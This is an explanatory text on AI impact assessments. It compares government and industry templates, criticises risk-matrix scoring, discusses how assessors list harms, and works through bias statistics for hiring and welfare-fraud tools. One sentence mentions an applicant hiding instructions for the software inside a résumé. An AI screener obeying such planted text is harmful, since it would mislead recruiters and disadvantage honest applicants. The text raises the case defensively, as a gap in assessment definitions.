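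*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects, with separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers. In one example, an AI system for personalized medicine that under-represents some groups may affect both their right to health and their right to non-discrimination. Starting from rights helps an assessor notice that one technical fault can cause several kinds of harm.

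The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), includes a template with headings for intended and unintended uses, data quality, models, languages and affected people. The template covers benefits as well as harms, and has separate headings for system failures and foreseeable misuse. Organizations set their own impact scales and their own thresholds for sensitive uses, so two companies could follow the standard and rate the same system differently.

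The draft defines foreseeable misuse as something that can result from the readily predictable behavior of intended users, who are the recruiters in the case of a résumé screener. An applicant who hides instructions for the software in a résumé is not an intended user, so an assessor who relied on this definition alone could miss the attack.

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote in 2021, guides discussion within a public body. Its first three parts cover why the body wants an algorithm, what data and method it will use, and how staff will use the output. The fourth covers which rights the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. Of the templates, it is the most demanding about whether an organization should use a system at all.

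In Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, a product team lists the people affected by each intended use and the benefits and harms to them. The team also considers whether some groups could get worse service, fewer opportunities or demeaning output. Uses that could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, safety or human rights go to a central office for further review.

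| Template | Bias | Security | Ethics | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Data testing, use of protected characteristics, performance for different groups | Risk of exploitation, data classification | Rights, dignity, autonomy, reasons for automating | A pass mark for bias or accuracy |
| EU, Article 27 | Risks to particular groups | No separate item | Legal rights and human oversight | A scoring method or a bias measure |
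| ISO/IEC 42005 | Data quality and harms to groups | Failures and foreseeable misuse, with a separate security assessment | Benefits and harms to people and society | A common scale |
| Dutch government | Bias in data, discrimination as a question of rights | Mainly protection of data | Public values, necessity and proportionality | An overall score |
| Microsoft | Quality of service, opportunities, stereotyping | Misuse, with most security work under other company policies | Sensitive and restricted uses | A duty to publish the result |

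All five leave much of the work to the person filling them in, and none replaces a threat model, which lists what attackers could want and how they could get it. More specific questions can help. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed asking whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic, and whether the department had tested the system with people with a range of disabilities. A direct question about proxies would make it harder for someone assessing a screener to overlook career breaks.

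### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Canada's tool adds up points for the whole system. Many risk assessments instead score each harm separately on a grid called a risk matrix. The assessor rates each harm's likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiplies the two. A harm rated 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity scores 12, and the organization deals with the highest-scoring harms first.

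The method can rank harms in the wrong order. Suppose the résumé screener sends rejection emails a day late. This is almost certain (5) but minor (2), so it scores 10. A leak of what applicants said about their disabilities is rare (1) but catastrophic (5), so it scores 5. Now suppose the delay affects 90% of applicants and costs each of them the equivalent of €5, while the leak has a 1% chance of happening and would cost each applicant €2,000. The expected loss per applicant is €4.50 for the delay and €20 for the leak. The delay scores twice as high as the leak, although the leak's expected loss is more than four times as large.

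This happens because the ratings are ordinal: they rank harms but don't measure how far apart they are. A harm with a severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a severity of 2. If the organization relabeled its five severity ratings 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, the harms would stay in the same order of severity, but the delay would score 15 and the leak 100, which would reverse their priority.

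Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the problem is worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Following a matrix can then be worse than choosing at random. Many harms in an impact assessment probably fit this pattern.

An organization could estimate probabilities and losses directly, but it often lacks the data, and there is no agreed price for discrimination or a loss of dignity. An easier fix is to refer every harm with the top severity rating to a senior official, however unlikely the harm seems. The official would then see the leak even though it scored only 5.

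### The uncertainty behind a single rating

A rating also doesn't show how much the assessor knows. Risk science treats risk as a combination of how severe and how uncertain the consequences are. Wilson and colleagues checked whether research on bias in hiring tools covers both. They found that 20 of 21 fairness measures capture only the size of a disparity. The other one measures how well someone could infer a trait such as sex from supposedly neutral data. They also found that 21 of 28 sets of published results (75%) gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

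They then reanalyzed an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified candidates for real job descriptions. For one model, GritLM, they compared how often white and Black men ranked in the top 50. The impact ratio averaged 0.763, but across individual rankings it varied from 0.042, nearly excluding one group, to 1.0, which means equal selection.

The estimated chance of harm depended on how harm was defined. The ratio was below the usual US threshold of 0.8 in 55% of rankings. It was below 0.666, a threshold the researchers derived from a test of statistical significance, in 21% of the same rankings. To account for both the choice of threshold and sampling error, Wilson and colleagues suggest giving the chance of harm as a range, from about 20% to 57%.

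A matrix would reduce this range to one number. If each step on the likelihood scale covers 20 percentage points, 21% is a 2 and 55% is a 3. With a severity of 4, the screener scores 8 or 12. In an organization that treats scores of 10 and above as high risk, the choice of threshold would decide whether the screener is rated high risk, and people reading the score would not know that a choice had been made.

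The experiment was large enough to estimate the average ratio precisely, at between 0.759 and 0.768. Wilson and colleagues still call the underlying knowledge weak because the experiment simplified how employers screen résumés and left out human reviewers, limitations that more data would not fix.

The researchers propose an "AI Risk Report Card" with separate entries for severity, random variation and how much the assessors know, followed by an overall rating. GritLM's overall rating is "very high risk". The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card helps people make decisions. A busy manager might read only the overall rating. But the separate entries would at least record what the assessors did not know, whereas Canada's scoring treats an unknown answer the same as a reassuring one.

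### The case for a crude score

The main argument for Canada's tool is that departments that give the same answers face the same requirements. Dawn Hall, an adviser at the secretariat, told Kaye that the score is an important way to tie the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. Without it, each department would choose its own safeguards, and one in a hurry to launch could choose very few. Outsiders can also recalculate a published score and see which answers decided it, which they can't do with an assessment written entirely in prose.

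The questionnaire is also fairly short, which limits the time needed to use it as widely as Canada does. An older version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had about 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes.

Consistent scoring achieves little, however, if departments answer the questions inconsistently. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page for federal staff, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists a guide intended to improve the "consistency and quality" of answers. Benoit Deshaies, who helps oversee the tool, told Kaye that the assessments have improved since 2019 but still vary in quality. IT departments often ran the early assessments, and he and Hall think the results are better when lawyers and program specialists take part.

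Outsiders may learn more from an assessment's supporting documents than from its score. Kaye describes how Canada's immigration department published a gender and diversity analysis along with its assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. Immigration lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorized applicants, which they could not have learned from an impact level.

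The defense is convincing as long as the score only sorts systems into levels of scrutiny. It does not make 44% a measurement of risk or justify the all-or-nothing deduction. Canada could keep a common score and still set a minimum level for any system with a very high impact on someone's rights or health. It could also give unknown answers the highest score instead of the lowest. Many systems would then get a high level early in design, but departments would have a reason to find the missing information before the second round. The department that didn't know six points' worth of answers would stay at Level III until it found them.

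## Listing who could be harmed and how

Assessors can only rate harms they have thought of, so they first need a list. They can build one by describing how the system is used, identifying the people it affects, working through known types of harm, searching past incidents and consulting the people affected.

### A tool that ranks benefit claims

Suppose an agency pays a weekly benefit to 100,000 people and buys software to find overpayments. The software scores each claim, and every year investigators open cases on the 2,000 with the highest scores. The agency suspends payments during an investigation, which takes six weeks on average. Investigators find an overpayment in 500 cases and nothing wrong in the other 1,500.

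*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) lists five things that describe a use of AI: its purpose, its capability, the field, the organization that deploys it and the people subject to it. In this example, the purpose is to recover money, the capability is ranking, the field is welfare, the deployer is the agency and the subjects are the claimants. The assessor also has to describe what happens after the software produces a score, because the worst of the listed harms would probably come from the suspension of payments, which is the agency's own rule and not part of the software.

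Only the investigators use the software, but it affects claimants and other people too. When payments stop, a claimant's children may go without things they need and a landlord may not get the rent. The files may contain details of former partners who never applied for anything. Some people entitled to the benefit may not claim it because they have heard about the investigations.

A taxonomy, which is a list of known types of harm, can prompt an assessor to consider harms that would not otherwise come to mind. In 2017 the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished harms of allocation, where a system distributes money or opportunities unfairly, from harms of representation, where it demeans or stereotypes people. Shelby and colleagues added three more types in 2023. Applied to the benefits tool, the five types might produce this list:

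| Type of harm | Example for the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Allocation | A claimant who did nothing wrong loses six weeks' payments |
| Representation | Staff come to see people from one neighborhood as dishonest |
| Quality of service | The tool makes more mistakes about people with irregular work, because their income changes every month |
| Interpersonal | A claimant under investigation suspects a former partner of having reported them |
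| Social system | People stop trusting the agency and don't claim what they are entitled to |

Past incidents can provide specific examples of harms that a taxonomy describes only in general terms. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of AI failures and held 869 incidents in January 2025, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). An assessor who searched only for welfare cases could miss useful ones from other fields. For example, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) discusses the company naviHealth, which used AI to deny insurance coverage for care that patients reportedly still needed. After reading about this case, an assessor might ask what happens to claimants while a wrong decision remains in effect.

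### Consulting the people affected

Claimants know details that no taxonomy lists, such as which bills they miss first when payments stop. A useful consultation would include people the agency has investigated, people who gave up on a claim, advice charities, and the agency's investigators. The assessor would explain the tool, ask what has gone wrong before, record each objection with the agency's answer, and show participants the revised list of harms.

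The explanation of possible harms has to be short enough to read. Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public either a one-page card or a full impact assessment report, then asked them to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The experiment did not test whether participants noticed harms that the card or report left out.

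Even people with relevant knowledge may not respond when consulted. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two English hospital teams that listed what could go wrong when staff used two antibiotics. The researchers then asked 56 other health professionals to comment on the lists, and only three replied. One of them pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. Consultation can find gaps, but emailing people to invite comments is a poor way to do it.

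Consultation also takes time from people who may have little to spare. The AI Now Institute argues that audits, including those that look beyond the technology, put most of the burden of holding algorithms to account on the people with the fewest resources. An agency could reduce this burden by paying claimants to take part.

Participants may disagree about what counts as harm. Investigators may see suspending payments as a way to protect public money, while claimants may see it as punishment before anyone has found a mistake. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) argues that assessments should allow for such conflicts and cover values beyond bias. An assessor following this advice would record both views and leave the decision to a named official.

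### Questions that error rates can't answer

The benefits tool could wrongly flag the same percentage of men and women, and of every ethnic group, and still carry out an unequal policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit can certify such a policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the system's objective. Their main example is a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. They call this "bias laundering": a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, auditors check the system against compliance measures, and the choice is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit.

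The benefits tool looks only for people who were overpaid. The agency could probably use the same records to find people who were underpaid and pay them what they are owed. Searching only for overpayments is a policy that favors the agency, and checking whether error rates are equal would not detect it.

Error rates also don't show who gains. If the average overpayment is €1,200, the agency recovers €600,000 from its 500 successful cases. If the benefit is €200 a week, it also withholds €1.8 million over six weeks from the 1,500 claimants who did nothing wrong. They then get the money back, but by that time some will have missed rent or borrowed at high interest. The agency's accounts would show the €600,000 but not the harm to these claimants.

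To contest a suspension of payments, a claimant needs to be able to find out what information led to the investigation, correct it, and reach an official who can restart the payments. An appeal that takes eight weeks cannot prevent the harm from a six-week suspension.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want existing assessments to also ask who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, including not using AI. Auditors would then ask who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors and who can contest a decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu also suggest that the EU require agencies to involve affected groups when a public use of AI has serious consequences. The AI Act only encourages this "where appropriate".

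However, assessors have no authority to set policy. If the law requires the agency to recover overpayments, an assessor who dislikes the law can't overrule it. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept this, but reply that the objective is already a policy choice, and that their questions make the choice visible and assign responsibility for it.

This reply is convincing for decisions that legislators did not make. A law may require the agency to recover overpayments without requiring it to rank claims, ignore underpayments or stop paying people before an investigator has found anything. Managers or the vendor made those choices, and an assessor can question them without challenging the law. If the legislature chose an unjust aim, the assessor can do little more than record who will be harmed by it. Ragnedda and Ruiu do not report testing their questions, so it is unclear whether organizations would answer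 honestly or change anything as a result.

### What the lists leave out

The best way to test a list of possible harms is to compare it with the harms the same system later caused. Little research on AI does this. The closest large-scale study, by Rao and colleagues, compares the types of risk that developers report with the types of harm in the AI Incident Database.

The researchers collected 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining sections and then to sort the risks and the incidents into seven categories.

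| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, such as fraud and deepfakes. Researchers covered it better than developers did, and it made up 17% of the risks in the MIT Risk Repository, which draws on 43 published frameworks. Researchers also wrote far more about social and economic harm, which made up 18% of the repository. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news, so its small share of incidents doesn't show that researchers worry about it too much.

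A more basic limitation is that the comparison shows how attention differs between groups, not how many harms they missed. A developer who adds two bias risks to a card lowers the share of fraud risks without having overlooked any fraud. The counts also include the 96% of risk sections that were exact duplicates, so a few widely copied paragraphs could have a large effect on the percentages. Still, the gap in malicious use is large enough to justify a specific question about it in any assessment. For the benefits tool, the assessor could ask whether criminals might learn to file false claims that get low scores.

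The hospital study is much smaller but measures missed risks more directly. Shebl and colleagues compared the two teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff at the same hospitals had reported over three years. Nine of the incidents (41%) were of types the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine involved missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The study shows that experienced people can map the main steps of their daily work correctly and still overlook a common failure. The 41% is a rough figure because staff probably didn't report every incident, and it comes from medicine rather than AI.

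In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analyzed 107 assessments by teams at a large audio-streaming company and eight interviews with staff. The assessment form had more than two dozen questions, including what the realistic worst cases were and whether the team had measured unequal outcomes. The teams found harms specific to their product. For example, a system that made compilations of an artist's work excluded artists with too few tracks, and fraud detection could cut off genuine subscribers.

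Several things limited what the teams could find. Many systems depended on others upstream, so a team often couldn't see the whole path to the listener. Some had inherited old software that few people understood. The company had trained staff in Crawford's two categories, but academic terms often seemed too vague to act on. The assessments also did not directly involve people who might have experienced the harms. The study has no independent list of harms to compare with the teams' answers, so the share they missed is unknown.

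An organization may also leave a harm out of a report deliberately. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) scored the detail of published evaluations of general-purpose models from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The 186 reports that developers released with their models averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap arises because the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these topics. But their interviews with developers suggest some omissions were deliberate. One developer said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay".

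### How prompts shape the list

Templates influence which harms people notice. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 university students work in small teams on an imagined video chatbot, which in one version interviewed job applicants. Each team completed a template from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Before and after filling it in, the students listed the three issues they thought most important.

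Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent, and their new concerns closely matched questions in the templates. Microsoft's template includes a question about stereotyping, and five students who used it added that concern, while nobody else did. The US template includes a question about effects on children, which several of its users added. The study had no group without a template, so discussion among teammates may explain part of the change, but it can't easily explain why the new concerns matched the templates. An agency that used the US template for its benefits tool would probably consider claimants' children but might still overlook their landlords.

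Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a technology organization where data scientists largely ignored the templates meant to prompt them. One data scientist skipped the fairness section, and another team filled in the forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

The researchers then tested whether vivid stories would get people more involved. In two tasks, they asked 29 practitioners to list possible harms from their own projects. Everyone did the first task without help. For the second, some read two ordinary stories about AI harms and the others read two that a language model had written to be concrete, severe and surprising. The researchers' example of a vivid story is about a maintenance system that kept delaying repairs to an elevator because only one disabled employee used it.

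| Group | Minutes on first task | Minutes on second task | New categories of harm in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Vivid stories | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

Both groups read their stories in the second task, so practice alone can't explain the difference. The result is good evidence that concrete examples make people think longer and more broadly. But Nahar and colleagues counted the harms without testing how likely they were. A dramatic story could lead an assessor to spend time on an improbable accident and miss an ordinary problem like a forgotten dose.

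### Whether two assessors would list the same harms

Very little research measures whether separate teams would produce the same list of harms for one AI system. *LITMUS* (2026), a collection of short risk descriptions for different uses of AI, cites earlier findings of low agreement among people trying to anticipate harms, and attributes it to subjectivity and to assessors' different positions in society.

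There is more evidence on how people rate harms already on a list. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a UK radiotherapy center scored 34 possible failures from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Their scores for 17 of the failures varied by more than five points on at least one scale. The staff then met, agreed on final scores, removed two failures and added four. The meeting improved the list, but the final scores no longer showed how much the staff had disagreed.

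Discussion may not resolve disagreements about values. The psychiatrists who disagreed about AI responses in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* worked from different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. The raters in *Beyond the Mandate* used a detailed rubric and nearly always agreed on how severe a security threat was. An agency could expect similar agreement on how many weeks a suspension lasts, but not on whether the suspension is fair.

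Assessors can record their uncertainty about severity instead of giving a single number. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An assessor who thinks a suspension usually does minor harm but sometimes leads to eviction could put 80 points on "minor" and 20 on "severe".

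Two independent lists would also give a rough idea of how many harms both teams had missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one team lists 12 harms for the benefits tool, another lists 10, and five appear on both lists, they have found 17 different harms. The second team found five of the first team's 12. If it found the same fraction of all the harms, there are 12 × 10 / 5 = 24 in total, and neither team found the other seven. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every harm is equally easy to spot. Teams that use the same template will tend to find the same harms, which makes the estimate too low.

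### Harms proposed by a language model

A language model can draft a long list of possible harms in seconds, but the items may be too general to use. In *LITMUS*, a card for AI in transportation warns that training data scraped from public sources probably contains toxic content. That warning would apply to almost any use of a language model, and it doesn't help with decisions specific to transportation.

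RiskLens starts from real incidents. A user describes a product, and GPT-4o classifies it by eight features, such as the technology, the field and the intended users. The system then ranks past incidents by how well their features and descriptions match the product's. For the highest-ranked incidents, a language model writes a scenario of how something similar could happen and suggests mitigations. RiskLens's collection contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products.

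For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that compared only the wording of the descriptions suggested a dispute about the images used to train an art generator. GPT-4o judged RiskLens's suggestion more relevant, as it did in 212 of 246 such comparisons (86.2%), and in 128 of 150 (85.3%) for products added later.

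These results are weaker than they look because GPT-4o, the judge, also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, so the two probably apply the same standard of relevance. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the choices. Their choices matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases (kappa 0.71). This is reasonable agreement, but the researchers had built the system.

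After a study with 21 users, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and the win rate rose to 91.4%. They had also revised the judging criteria using the same users' feedback, so this rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one. The users rated their own risk plans more highly after using RiskLens, but the study had no control group, and people might prefer a second draft to a first even without the tool.

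Language models may also be poor judges of severity. Nahar and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 30 stories with a researcher's. Agreement (kappa) was 0.94 on whether a story was surprising but only 0.48 on whether the harm was severe, because GPT-4o rated too many ordinary stories as severe. If an agency let a model both write and rate its list of harms, it could end up with many rated "severe" and no good way to choose among them.

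None of these experiments shows whether a model finds harms that people would miss. To test that, researchers could pick a system with a known failure, describe it as it was beforehand to a model trained before the failure became public, and check whether the model lists what went wrong. They would also need to count false alarms and give the same task to human assessors. Until someone does this, an agency could reasonably have its staff and claimants write their lists first, then use a model to look for gaps.

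## Measuring bias

After listing unequal treatment as a possible harm, an assessor can often measure whether it is happening. The calculation is short, but its result depends on five earlier choices: which decision to test, which groups to compare, what data to use, what to measure and how large a gap counts as a problem.

### Five choices before the arithmetic

A résumé screener affects who reaches a recruiter, who gets an interview and who gets the job, and a gap between groups can appear at one stage and not at another. If the software produces a score, the gap can also depend on the cutoff. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about four million applications to employers that used pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores people on how they play online games. The paper counts any score above 0.5 as a recommendation, but some employers sort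 applicants into finer tiers. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 54 of 100 women score above 0.5, while 20 men and 12 women score above 0.8. Women pass 90% as often as men at the lower cutoff but only 60% as often at the higher one. An employer that interviews only people above 0.8 would underestimate the gap if it tested for bias at 0.5.

The choice of groups can hide a gap completely. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the screener passes 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. Comparing men with women, or white applicants with Black applicants, shows no gap, because half of each group passes. Only a comparison of all four groups shows that white women and Black men pass two-thirds as often as white men and Black women.

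Records of past decisions show what happened to real applicants, but many applicants don't state their race or sex, and pooling records from several jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Submitting invented applications that differ only in the name tests whether the name itself affects the decision.

The assessor should choose the measure and the threshold before seeing any results, because someone who tries enough measures will probably find one that the system passes. There are many to choose from in hiring, where Wilson and colleagues reviewed 21. On average, each measure appeared in fewer than two studies, which makes the studies hard to compare.

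### Selection rates, ratios and chance

The usual measure in US hiring is the impact ratio, $r$, which compares the groups' selection rates, $s$:

$$s = \frac{\text{number selected}}{\text{number of applicants}}, \qquad r = \frac{s_{\text{group}}}{s_{\text{most-selected group}}}$$

Suppose a screener passes 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 22 of 50 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 44%, so the impact ratio is 0.44 / 0.60 = 0.73, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the US four-fifths rule. But group B has so few applicants that chance could account for much of the gap. Passing two more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

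The two-proportion z-test estimates how easily chance could produce the gap. It first pools the groups to get an overall selection rate, $\hat{p}$, then divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect at that rate:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants. The pooled rate is 142 / 250 = 0.568, the denominator is 0.078, and z is 0.16 / 0.078 = 2.04. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant when z reaches 1.96, which would happen in about one test in 20 if the two groups had the same chance of selection. Following US guidance, Bommasani and colleagues count a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The screener meets both conditions, so its result counts as adverse impact.

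If every number is halved, 60 of 100 people from group A pass and 11 of 25 from group B. The selection rates and their ratio stay the same, but z falls to 1.44 and the screener passes the significance test. An employer could get this result by testing six months of applications instead of a year's.

A pass in a small test is therefore weak evidence of fairness. If the true selection rates are 60% and 44%, a test with 100 applicants from one group and 25 from the other finds a significant gap only about 30% of the time. To find it 80% of the time, the test would need about 470 applicants in total, split in the same proportions. Bommasani and colleagues leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race, but even 30 is very few. If a screener passes ten of 15 people from one group and five of 15 from the other, the second group's selection rate is half the first's, yet the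 difference is not statistically significant (z = 1.83).

Reporting a range would show this. For the halved example, a standard approximation puts the impact ratio between 0.46 and 1.17. The data are therefore compatible with both severe discrimination against group B and a small advantage for it, but a reader who sees only "pass" learns of neither possibility.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women pass, z is about 4.5 although the ratio is 0.98. The z-test shows how hard a gap is to explain by chance, not how much it matters, so there is good reason to require a low ratio as well. Because z depends on sample size, no fixed ratio can stand for statistical significance. Wilson and colleagues' alternative threshold of 0.666 comes from comparing 20 selections with 30, which gives a z of 2.0 if each group has 50 members. With 500 in each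 group and a top selection rate of 60%, a ratio of about 0.90 would be significant.

Testing many jobs also produces false alarms. If an employer tests 20 jobs where both groups have the same chance, there is a 64% probability that at least one will show a significant gap. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. It reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They add that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in law, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

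The 0.8 threshold comes from legal tradition. Wilson and colleagues point out that no empirical evidence shows it marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9. The ratio also depends on whether the assessor counts successes or failures. If 98% of one group and 96% of another pass a screening step, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.98, but people in the second group are twice as likely to fail.

### Errors, and why they can't all be equal

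Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were right. Where someone later learns the truth, an assessor can compare errors instead. Take software that flags benefit claims as possible overpayments. Three measures describe its mistakes:

- The false positive rate is the share of correctly paid claims that the software flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of overpaid claims that it fails to flag.
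- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are overpaid.

The false positive rate matters most to a claimant who has done nothing wrong, while precision matters most to an investigator deciding whether to follow up a flag. Each could reasonably ask for their measure to be equal across groups, but a system usually can't equalize both when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of claims that are really overpaid. For example, 20% of claims from people with steady work might be overpaid, compared with 40% from people with irregular work, whose income is harder to report correctly.

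| | Steady work | Irregular work |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Overpaid claims | 600 | 1,200 |
| Overpaid claims flagged | 420 | 840 |
| Correct claims flagged | 280 | 560 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 31.1% |

The software finds the same share of overpayments in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable for both. But among people whose claims are correct, those with irregular work are nearly three times as likely to be investigated. This is because their group has more flags, and so more mistaken ones, spread over fewer correct claims.

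This follows from the definitions. With $p$ as the base rate, the software correctly flags a fraction $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of all claims. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the share of correctly paid claims, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

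If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different values of $p$, their false positive rates must differ, unless the software makes no mistaken flags. The agency could instead hold the false positive rate at 11.7% and the false negative rate at 30% for both groups. Precision would then be 60% for steady work and 80% for irregular work, so a flag would be more likely to be correct for a claimant with irregular work.

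This conflict became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica called it racially biased because its false positive and false negative rates differed between Black and white defendants. Experts in educational and psychological testing had long used another standard, under which a test is fair if the same score predicts the same outcome in every group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that the gaps ProPublica found follow directly from applying a tool that meets this standard to groups with different reoffending rates.

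The 2017 version of the paper gives the equation above and puts those rates at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, those figures would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova concluded that a tool that is fair by the testing standard can still produce a disparate impact if courts give stricter penalties to people with high scores. That standard concerns only whether a score has the same predictive meaning for each group, and the harm also depends on what a court does with the score.

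### Which measure for which decision

For hiring, selection rates are usually the most practical measure. An employer rarely finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so it can't calculate a false negative rate. US enforcement guidance uses selection rates, and pymetrics accepts that standard. The main objection is that applicants from different groups may differ in relevant qualifications, so unequal rates need not mean unfair treatment. Even so, a low ratio of one group's rate to another's is a reason to investigate. The legal basis for comparing selection rates is less secure than it was. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put the US doctrine of disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, with unclear consequences.

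In fraud detection, the false positive rate deserves the most weight because it measures how often people who did nothing wrong are flagged. Managers may prefer equal precision, which makes investigators' time equally productive in each group. An agency has to decide whose interest comes first, as Amsterdam had to for its welfare-fraud model. If investigators open only flagged cases, the agency never learns how many overpayments the software missed or how many unflagged claims were correct. Checking a random sample of unflagged claims would let it estimate both.

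Medical triage is different because the software allocates help. The worst error is to overlook someone who is seriously ill, so the false negative rate is the natural measure to start with. When places are limited and patients get a score instead of a yes or no, calibration is also useful. A score is calibrated if patients with the same score have the same average need, whatever their group. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, chose calibration for this reason, and because they accepted that no tool can meet every definition of fairness at once. Their study also showed that whether a score is calibrated depends on how "need" is defined.

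### When the software predicts the wrong thing

Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors for consideration. The researchers obtained scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

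The developer trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the scores against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

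The two results are compatible because $1,801 less a year is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare demands, and lower trust in the health system. A model that accurately predicts this lower spending will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not prevent this.

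The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% of those who automatically qualified. Ragnedda and Ruiu present this increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the study tested that replacement separately and found a smaller change.

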